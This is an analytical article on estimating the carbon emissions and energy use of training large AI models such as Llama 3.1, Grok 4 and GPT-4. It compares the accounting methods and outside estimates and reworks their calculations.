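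The GPU-hours are easier to check. Training 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs by the standard rule. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* lists speeds of 380 to 430 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU. At 400 trillion, training would take 25 million GPU-hours. Restarts, later training stages and tokens beyond 15 trillion could plausibly account for the other 5 or 6 million.

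### What rated power leaves out

A GPU in training usually draws less than its rated power. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open 65-billion-parameter model, reports about 340 watts for each A100, so using the rated 400 would have overstated the GPUs' electricity use by 18%. Power use also fluctuates. Meta's researchers, quoted by Willison, describe tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power use at once, for example while they all wait for one another. This can shift a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts.

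But Meta's 700 watts per H100 covers only the GPU, not the rest of the server. Newkirk and colleagues found that a whole server draws 959 watts per H100. At that power, the 405-billion-parameter model's emissions would be about 12,200 tonnes, 37% above Meta's figure. Meta's total is therefore probably too low, because omitting the other equipment lowers it more than overstating the GPUs' power raises it.

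The cards also leave out hardware manufacturing and development runs. For the first Llama models, Meta estimated development emissions at 1,015 tonnes, compared with 300 for the four final runs. That estimate may be too low, because it assumes 2,638 megawatt-hours, which by Meta's formula is what 2,048 GPUs would use in four months. Meta reports that the work took about five months, which would give nearly 1,300 tonnes.

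Problems during training can account for part of the difference. K2's developers attribute 49.8 tonnes to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error. This adds 30% to the 165.9 tonnes for pre-training itself.

### Thousands of tonnes and zero

Since Llama 3.1, Meta's model cards have given both location-based and market-based emissions. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the location-based figure is 8,930 tonnes and the market-based figure is zero. Meta says it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020, which makes the market-based figure zero even if the local power stations burned coal or gas.

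For the earlier models, Meta had instead written that its sustainability programme "directly offset" all their emissions. An offset pays for a reduction elsewhere, whereas the market-based method gives credit for buying clean electricity. It is unclear from the cards whether Meta changed its practice or only its description.

The main argument for the market-based method is that a company can't control the mix of its local grid but can pay for clean power. A location-based total gives it no credit for signing a contract that makes a new wind farm possible. In the consultation on the GHG Protocol's electricity rules, many respondents argued that the method is meant to describe what a company buys, so a certificate needs no physical link to the electricity it uses. Others wanted purchases to match consumption in time and place, partly because they doubted that looser claims finance new clean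 capacity. Some would allow claims only for newer projects.

The location-based method applies the same emissions rate to every user of a grid. A company can lower its total only by using less electricity or moving to a cleaner grid, both of which are relevant to how a model was trained. The drawback is that the company gets the same figure whether or not it has financed a wind farm.

The location-based figure is much more useful for comparing training runs. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 21 times as many GPU-hours to train as the smallest, yet both have market-based emissions of zero. The market-based figure reflects how Meta buys electricity, so it would have been zero however wasteful the training was.

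### The revision of the electricity rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its rules in 2022. A working group of about 45 experts drafted the proposals, and the organisation's standards board approved them for consultation in July 2025. The draft would require large organisations to match their consumption with clean electricity hour by hour. It would also require clean electricity to come from sources that could plausibly deliver it to the user.

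It would also require companies to count unmatched electricity at the emission rate of the residual mix, the grid's average after removing clean power that others have claimed. Where nobody publishes a residual mix, they would have to assume that the electricity came from fossil fuels. Lacoste and colleagues give a fully fossil rate of 0.82 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At that rate, if hourly matching covered 80% of the 21,588 megawatt-hours used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, the other 20% would add about 3,500 tonnes to a total that is now zero.

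Companies would have to calculate location-based figures using the most precise carbon intensity that is free, public and from a credible source. A national average would often not qualify. However, the rules apply to companies' own emissions reports, not to model cards.

The consultation began in October 2025 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants submitted 62% of the responses. According to Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, 22% of respondents strongly favoured hourly matching. Many respondents feared that strict rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. The draft exempted smaller organisations and protected existing contracts to limit that risk, but some supporters of stricter rules thought these concessions would weaken the effect. In July 2026 the board sent the question back to the working group.

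### How well outsiders can do

Meta's figures give outsiders something to test their methods against. Wang and colleagues made such a test in *Hugging Carbon*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their total of 60,000 tonnes for 5,227 open models, each with more than 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, combines three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What the developer disclosed | Share of emissions | Assumed uncertainty |
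|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware, with GPU-hours or FLOPs | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | Enough to work out the FLOPs | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | At most the number of parameters | 7% | 120% |

Weighting the uncertainties by the shares gives an overall uncertainty of about 45%. Wang and colleagues put it at roughly 40%, or 24,000 tonnes. This calculation assumes that the errors are all in the same direction. Random errors in thousands of estimates would largely cancel out, but shared errors, such as treating every unidentified GPU as an A100, would not.

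The total depends heavily on a few models. The estimate for the largest Llama 3.1 model alone is 8,176 tonnes, about a seventh of the whole. Their comparisons with disclosed figures include close matches and large misses:

| Model | Estimate (t) | Disclosed (t) | Estimate ÷ disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, three sizes | 412 | 384 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,010 | 1,900 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,176 | 8,930 | 0.92 |
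| BLOOM | 25 | 24.7 | 1.01 |
| OLMoE | 30 | 18 | 1.67 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 13 | 19 | 0.68 |

Some of the close matches are partly luck. The Llama 2 comparison omits the 34-billion-parameter model, so the disclosed figure is 384 tonnes rather than 539. Its 7% error is also the net result of larger errors that partly cancel, as the estimate is 16% too low for the 13-billion-parameter model and 12% too high for the 70-billion-parameter model. For BLOOM, the estimate includes cooling and the rest of the server, but the disclosed 24.7 tonnes covers only the GPUs.

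OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI. Wang and colleagues multiply their estimates for such models by 1.5, because the chips spend extra time sending tokens to the right experts. Without that factor, the estimate would be about 20 tonnes, much closer to the disclosed 18. *LLMCarbon* (2023), an earlier estimation method, also had larger errors for sparse models like OLMoE than for dense ones.

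### Whether utilisation cancels out

Utilisation cancels out of the formula in the main text of *Hugging Carbon*, but not in the appendix version. The appendix version assumes that the GPUs draw their full average power for the whole run, and low utilisation raises the estimate by making the run longer.

The largest Llama 3.1 model shows how much the choice matters. The calculation below is new and uses the appendix's values for an H100, 600 watts and 45% utilisation, with a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 0.385:

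3.645 × 10²⁵ FLOPs ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs/s × 3,600) = 10.2 million GPU-hours at peak speed

Main text: 10.2 million h × 600 W × 1.2 = 7,370 MWh, or 2,840 t

Appendix: (10.2 million h ÷ 0.45) × 764 W × 1.2 = 20,850 MWh, or 8,030 t

The 764 watts include the appendix's allowance for the rest of the server and the network. The calculation gives a result within 2% of the published 8,176 tonnes, so Wang and colleagues almost certainly kept utilisation in it for this model. The formula in the main text, where utilisation cancels out, would give about a third of the emissions. The cancellation also defeats the purpose of the efficiency measure that they derive from that formula.

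Average emissions per unit of computation are also no use for estimating a large model's emissions, because the average gives a tiny, inefficient job as much weight as a huge one. The reported average for language models is 0.13 tonnes per 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At that rate, GPT-3 would have emitted about 41,000 tonnes instead of 552.

The estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too low by a factor of 1.9, also mostly because of utilisation. The GPU-hours Meta reports imply a utilisation of 28%, and assuming 45% would by itself make the estimate too low by a factor of 1.6. The model card lists the hours, so the error was avoidable. Using them in the appendix's method gives about 2,260 tonnes, 19% above Meta's figure.

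### What the hit rates measure

Wang and colleagues found 338 models with disclosed emissions and discarded 46 of the disclosures as unreliable or implausible. They compared their own estimates with the other 292 and excluded the smallest and largest errors. Of the remaining estimates, 74% were within a factor of 2 of the disclosed figure and 82% were within a factor of 3.

They describe the trimming inconsistently, as removing 5% of the models at each end and as keeping 95% of them. The trimming has little effect either way. Even if they removed 5% at each end, putting those models back would lower the rates to about 72% and 79% at the lowest.

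A more serious limitation is that most disclosed figures are themselves calculations. Electricity use has been published for only 15 of the 5,227 models. When an estimate agrees with one of Meta's figures, that means two similar formulas gave similar answers, and both could be wrong about the real power draw.

The test also favours well-documented models. To imitate models with less documentation, Wang and colleagues hid some of the data for models in the first tier and estimated their emissions again. The median error was 57% when the FLOPs were still available. It rose to 99% when little more than the number of parameters was left, and a tenth of the errors exceeded 192%. Guessing zero for every model would always give an error of 100%, which is about the same as that median and well below the largest errors. The third tier's estimates are therefore almost useless for individual models,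 but they make up only 7% of the total, so their errors have little effect on it.

### Calculators and trackers

An estimator who knows the chip, the hours and the region can estimate emissions more accurately. Knowing the hours removes the need to guess the utilisation. Results from the ML Emissions Calculator of Lacoste and colleagues were 0.53 to 1.64 times Google's own figures, all within a factor of 2, while about a quarter of the estimates in *Hugging Carbon* were off by more than that.

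Tracking tools record power during the run. CodeCarbon logs the hardware's power draw and multiplies the energy used by the grid's carbon intensity. CarbonTracker can also predict a run's total from its early stages. Outsiders can't use either tool after training ends. Wang and colleagues also criticise trackers for covering too little of the equipment and relying on average grid data.

Mistakes in using or reporting the results can cause much larger errors. Hugging Face has an emissions field that relies on CodeCarbon, and one entry, for a text-moderation model, was 0.04 grams, about the emissions from running an A100 for one second. The page for Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B once listed 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times GPT-3's emissions for about a hundredth of the computation, but the figure has since been removed.

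### Who still publishes figures

Luccioni and colleagues link the decline in disclosure since 2022, when it peaked at 10%, to the shift toward commercial AI after ChatGPT, whose developer revealed little about its training. None of the notable models they reviewed from before 2019 came with energy or emissions figures.

The most widely used models are no better documented. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many language models, with published environmental data. Measured by tokens, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with enough data for an indirect estimate and 2% to models with published figures.

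*Hugging Carbon*, published in August 2025, found usable emissions figures for 292 (5.6%) of 5,227 popular open models. Only 54 had a stated training region and only five a stated carbon intensity, so readers can break down very few of the published totals. Across all 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, about one in 900 had an entry in the emissions field. These shares are not directly comparable with the 10% for notable models in 2022, because the two studies cover different kinds of model.

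Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index that grades developers' openness, gives Meta a point for disclosing Llama 4's carbon emissions but none for its energy use, because the model card lists watts instead of megawatt-hours. Multiplying the GPU hours listed there by the rated power gives 5,166 megawatt-hours, of which Scout accounts for 3,500. Luccioni and colleagues give Scout's 3,500 as the upper end of the known range for pre-training a language model, but the same calculation for the largest Llama 3.1 model gives a figure six times as high.

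The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the models' known or estimated energy consumption in technical documentation that regulators can request. Developers do not have to publish these figures or record emissions.

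## Grok 4 and GPT-4, estimated from outside

Unlike Meta, neither xAI nor OpenAI has published GPU-hours for Grok 4 or GPT-4, so every estimate depends on inferring how many chips ran and for how long. An outside estimate for Llama 3 70B differed from Meta's figure by a factor of 1.9, but estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4 can't be checked against a developer's figure.

### From Grok 3's chips to 150,000 tonnes

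Scaling up from Grok 3, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs to train Grok 4. The remaining steps use standard values, with energy in gigawatt-hours (GWh), each equal to 1,000 megawatt-hours:

246 million h × 700 W = 172 GWh (GPUs at rated power)

172 GWh × 2.03 = 350 GWh (adding other hardware, such as network switches)

350 GWh × 1.2 = 420 GWh (adding cooling and power conversion)

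420 GWh × 0.75 = 315 GWh (average power instead of peak)

315 GWh × 0.49 t/MWh = 154,000 t

The published headline figures are 310 GWh and 150,000 tonnes. Dividing rounded figures gives 1.26 kilowatts per chip and 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, slightly below the 1.28 and 0.49 used in the calculation.

The power figure is reasonable. Without the PUE of 1.2, it comes to 1,066 watts per H100, 11% above the 959 watts that Newkirk and colleagues found for a GPU and its share of the server. Switches outside the servers could account for the difference. But the factor of 2.03 may be based on an older chip, since it matches the ratio between the 6.5 kilowatts of a server with eight A100s and the 3.2 kilowatts of its GPUs. Using the ratio for an H100 server, 1.82, would lower the total to 138,000 tonnes.

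xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which, according to Epoch AI, "appears to have primarily been powered by" mobile gas turbines at the time. The estimate therefore uses a typical carbon intensity for gas, 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, for all the electricity. Small mobile turbines usually burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than large modern power stations, so the true value could be higher. Any electricity from the local grid would probably lower it, since the American average is about 0.37. If half the electricity had come from a grid with that average intensity, total emissions would be about 135,000 tonnes.

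### Stanford's 72,816 tonnes

The latest AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts Grok 4 at 72,816 tonnes in its chapter *Research and Development* (2026). This is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

Stanford HAI's AI Index team used the online calculator by Lacoste and colleagues, with GPU-hours from Epoch AI's database or developers' papers, according to the appendix to the *AI Index Report 2026*. They entered newer chips, such as the H100, as A100s, which are rated at 400 watts. They left out idle infrastructure and chose the region based on where the developer's team was located.

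The appendix does not list the inputs for each model, but they can be worked out. With 246 million hours at 400 watts, a carbon intensity of 0.74 gives the published figure to the last digit:

246 million h × 400 W = 98.4 GWh

98.4 GWh × 0.74 t/MWh = 72,816 t

This reconstruction makes it possible to locate the factor of two:

| Input | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours (millions) | 246 | 246 | 1.0 |
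| Rated power per chip (W) | 700 | 400 | 1.75 |
| Other hardware | × 2.03 | left out | 2.03 |
| PUE | 1.2 | left out | 1.2 |
| Average power ÷ peak | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Energy (GWh)** | **315** | **98** | **3.2** |
| Carbon intensity (t/MWh) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| **CO2e (t)** | **154,000** | **72,816** | **2.1** |

The two energy estimates differ by more than a factor of three, but the emissions estimates differ by less because Stanford uses a higher carbon intensity. Combining Epoch AI's energy figure with Stanford's carbon intensity would give a total of 233,000 tonnes.

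Epoch AI's inputs for chip power and carbon intensity are better. The 72,816-tonne estimate counts H100-hours but uses the power draw of an A100, which is lower than an H100's. Its carbon intensity of 0.74 is also well above the usual value for gas. The estimate should therefore not serve as the lower end of a range for Grok 4, and its five digits are not evidence of its precision.

Neither figure tests the other's chip-hours, which are the same number. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements about them are "often vague". The chapter's figure for Grok 3, 59,200 tonnes, helps to show what the scaling assumption was. At the same 400 watts and 0.74, it corresponds to exactly 200 million hours, so Grok 4 apparently got 23% more than Grok 3. The next table changes one input at a time:

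| Change to Epoch AI's estimate | Energy (GWh) | CO2e (t) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 315 | 154,000 |
| 200 million H100-hours, as for Grok 3 | 256 | 125,000 |
| 300 million H100-hours | 384 | 188,000 |
| Average American grid (0.37) | 315 | 116,000 |

Training Grok 4 probably emitted between 100,000 and 200,000 tonnes, if the estimate of chip-hours is roughly right. If xAI used half or twice as many, the total would halve or double.

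### GPT-4 and one leaked chip count

Estimates for GPT-4 usually start from a claim that OpenAI used 25,000 A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. Farrow (2025), in *Musings on LLMs*, describes this as leaked data. Tor Björn Minde, writing for the Swedish research institute RISE, says that OpenAI "revealed" the same numbers, and calculates about 50 GWh from them. Presenting a leak as a disclosure is a small example of a problem that Luccioni and colleagues warn about, in which best-effort estimates can pass from one analysis to the next until people treat them as accurate measurements.

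Twenty-five thousand chips provide 54 million chip-hours in 90 days and 60 million in 100. Three published estimates use hours in this range:

| Estimate | Chip-hours (millions) | Power per chip (W) | PUE | Energy (GWh) | Carbon intensity (t/MWh) | CO2e (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 54 | 400 | left out | 21.6 | 0.24 | 5,184 |
| Falk and colleagues | 57 | 400 | left out | 22.8 | 0.41 | 9,700 |
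| Ludvigsen | 54 | 813 | 1.18 | 52 | 0.24 | 12,456 |

Some of these inputs are reconstructions. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) had already given 5,184 tonnes, and the values in the table reproduce that figure exactly. The carbon intensity of 0.24 is California's, where OpenAI has its headquarters, which fits the practice of choosing the region by the team's location.

For *More than Carbon* (2025), Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues took an A100 apart and analysed its materials to estimate the environmental impact of making, using and discarding it. For GPT-4 they assumed 57 million chip-hours, the middle of the leaked range, and electricity from Iowa. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* cites their total as 9,700 tonnes. This is consistent with their other results, which attribute 96.8% of the emissions to use. At their figure of 5.4 grams per GPU-hour, everything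 except electricity comes to about 310 tonnes, or 3.2% of the total. The remaining 9,390 tonnes imply a carbon intensity of 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour.

Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen's estimate, published online in Towards Data Science, includes the power used by the whole server, 6.5 kilowatts for eight GPUs. The table gives the PUE implied by his total. His range goes up to 14,994 tonnes.

The 15,000 tonnes often quoted for GPT-4 is the top of that range, rounded. The blogger Andy Masley chose it in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* as the highest figure he could defend. The entire 2.4-fold gap between Ludvigsen's estimate and Stanford's comes from counting the whole server (a factor of 2.03) and from the PUE (a factor of 1.18). Masley attributes most of the gap to carbon intensity, but both estimates use about 0.24.

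*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* starts from the amount of computation instead, 21 to 30 million times 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and multiplies it by 200 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOPs to get 4,200 to 6,000 tonnes. The paper calls that rate very conservative and settles on 10,000 tonnes, noting that this agrees with Falk and colleagues. But its FLOP count comes from speculative sources that also rely on hardware and training time, so it may derive from the same leak. The agreement between Falk and colleagues and Ludvigsen is not good evidence either, because Falk and colleagues assume a dirtier grid, which offsets the equipment they leave out. They tested how their result would change if each GPU drew between 300 and 500 watts, well below the 813 watts of a GPU with its share of the server.

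Combining the most complete parts of each estimate gives a better one. This calculation is new, and it borrows the ratio of average to peak power from Epoch AI's work on Grok 4:

57 million h × 813 W × 0.75 × 1.18 = 41 GWh

41 GWh × 0.41 t/MWh ≈ 17,000 t

Using California's 0.24 instead of Iowa's 0.41 would give 9,800 tonnes. So 15,000 tonnes is a plausible central figure for the final training run in Iowa and is not especially high.

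Masley's 15,000 tonnes is too low as an upper limit for the whole project. He argues that it could also cover experiments and manufacturing, because Epoch AI's median ratio of total development computing to the final run is 2.2, and 2.2 times Stanford's 5,184 tonnes is about 11,400. But Stanford's figure omits more than half of the equipment's electricity. Applying the same ratio to Ludvigsen's 12,456 tonnes gives 27,400. Masley later doubles his figure to 30,000 tonnes to allow for anything he might have missed, and says his argument still holds.

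These estimates all depend on the leaked chip count. If the leak was wrong by a factor of two, the estimates are too, even if they agree with each other.

### Models released since Grok 4

No well-founded estimate exists for the leading commercial models released in late 2025 and 2026. Stanford HAI's chart of training emissions ends with Grok 4, and the chapter reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) cautions that its values for closed models come from secondary estimates, not audited disclosures. The reliable figures from this period are for open models such as Olmo 3, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

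Masley roughly estimates that training a current leading model emits 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes. He starts with Grok 4's 310 GWh and calculates what the run would emit on cleaner grids, which is about 115,000 tonnes on the American average and 62,000 in California. He then allows for models that needed less computing. The range is a sensible guess for models up to the size of Grok 4, but it uses no information about any particular newer model.

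Masley's estimate could also go out of date quickly. Masley cites training costs growing 2.4-fold a year. If energy use grew at the same rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use about 740 GWh and emit 275,000 tonnes on an average American grid. More efficient chips could slow that growth, and developers may not have kept to the trend, so 275,000 tonnes is no better an estimate for a real model than 80,000 tonnes, the middle of Masley's range.

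### Car lifetimes and compact discs

How large these totals seem depends heavily on the comparison. Stanford HAI writes that Grok 4's 72,816 tonnes are more than the lifetime emissions of an average car; they are about 1,200 times as much. Quartz equated the same total with roughly 1,000 cars. The car figure comes from the 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues, but its units got mixed up. Stanford's 63 tons are American short tons, equal to 57 metric tonnes. On that basis, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 equals the lifetime emissions of about 2,700 cars. By Epoch AI's figures, it is also less than an average Boeing airliner emits in four years.

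Even comparisons with people depend on the measure used. Falk and colleagues equate the 9,700 tonnes emitted in training GPT-4 with the annual climate budget of 11,522 people, where each person's budget is an equal share of what the planet can sustain. Epoch AI puts an average American's emissions at 14.3 tonnes a year, so the same training run matches the yearly emissions of only about 680 Americans.

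Masley thinks all comparisons with an individual's cars, flights or yearly emissions are misleading. He likens training a model to manufacturing a product, so he thinks the total should be compared with the emissions of other products that have hundreds of millions of users, or divided by the number of users. Apple's figures imply that making a year's supply of iPhone 16s emitted about 12 million tonnes, or 33,000 tonnes a day. GPT-4's training, at 15,000 tonnes, would equal less than half a day of iPhone 16 manufacturing. If ChatGPT had 100 to 200 million weekly users at the time, each user's share was 75 to 150 grams, a little less than the emissions from manufacturing a compact disc.

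The calculation gives similar results for newer models because the number of users has grown along with emissions. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users when Masley wrote, and 80,000 tonnes divided among them is 89 grams each. He also divides Grok 4's 154,000 tonnes by 900 million and gets 171 grams, but that uses ChatGPT's user count instead of Grok's. If Grok 4 had 50 million users, the share would be about 3 kilograms each. The per-user figure is only as accurate as the user count, and it is much higher for a large model that few people adopt.

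Comparisons between products should also count the same sources of emissions on both sides. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* points out that comparing a life-cycle figure for AI with the fuel burned on a flight is misleading, because the flight figure omits making the aircraft and transporting the fuel. Masley acknowledges that his comparison with iPhones leaves out both the phone factories and the data centres.

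### Repeated training and the total

The main reply to Masley is that the climate responds to total emissions, which don't fall when they are divided among more people. Developers also keep training new models. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* counts more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale by January 2025 and assigns 10,000 tonnes to each, for a total of 300,000 tonnes, about what 33,000 Europeans emit in a year. The total is crude because it assumes the same emissions for every model, but repeated training does add up. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 later emitted half as much as all those models combined.

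Training emissions per user remain small even if a company trains several models a year. Suppose a company with 900 million users trains four models a year, each emitting 80,000 tonnes in its final run, and that development raises the total 5.3-fold, as it did for Olmo 3. Each user's share is then 1.9 kilograms a year, or about 0.01% of an average American's emissions. The company's total is 1.7 million tonnes a year, as much as 119,000 Americans emit.

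Both results follow from the same assumptions, but they matter for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot can reasonably ignore 1.9 kilograms. For a company choosing where to build a data centre, or a government deciding whether to permit gas turbines beside it, the relevant figure is 1.7 million tonnes. Masley's comparison with iPhones does not settle that decision, because a source of emissions can be worth reducing even if another is larger. By his figures, moving Grok 4's training from gas to California's grid would have saved about 90,000 tonnes at no loss to its users.

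Masley limits his argument to individual models and accepts that all AI training together may come to use whole percentage points of American electricity. A single training run is a small part of the growth in demand. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At full capacity, they would use as much electricity in about ten and a half hours as Epoch AI estimates for the whole of Grok 4's training.
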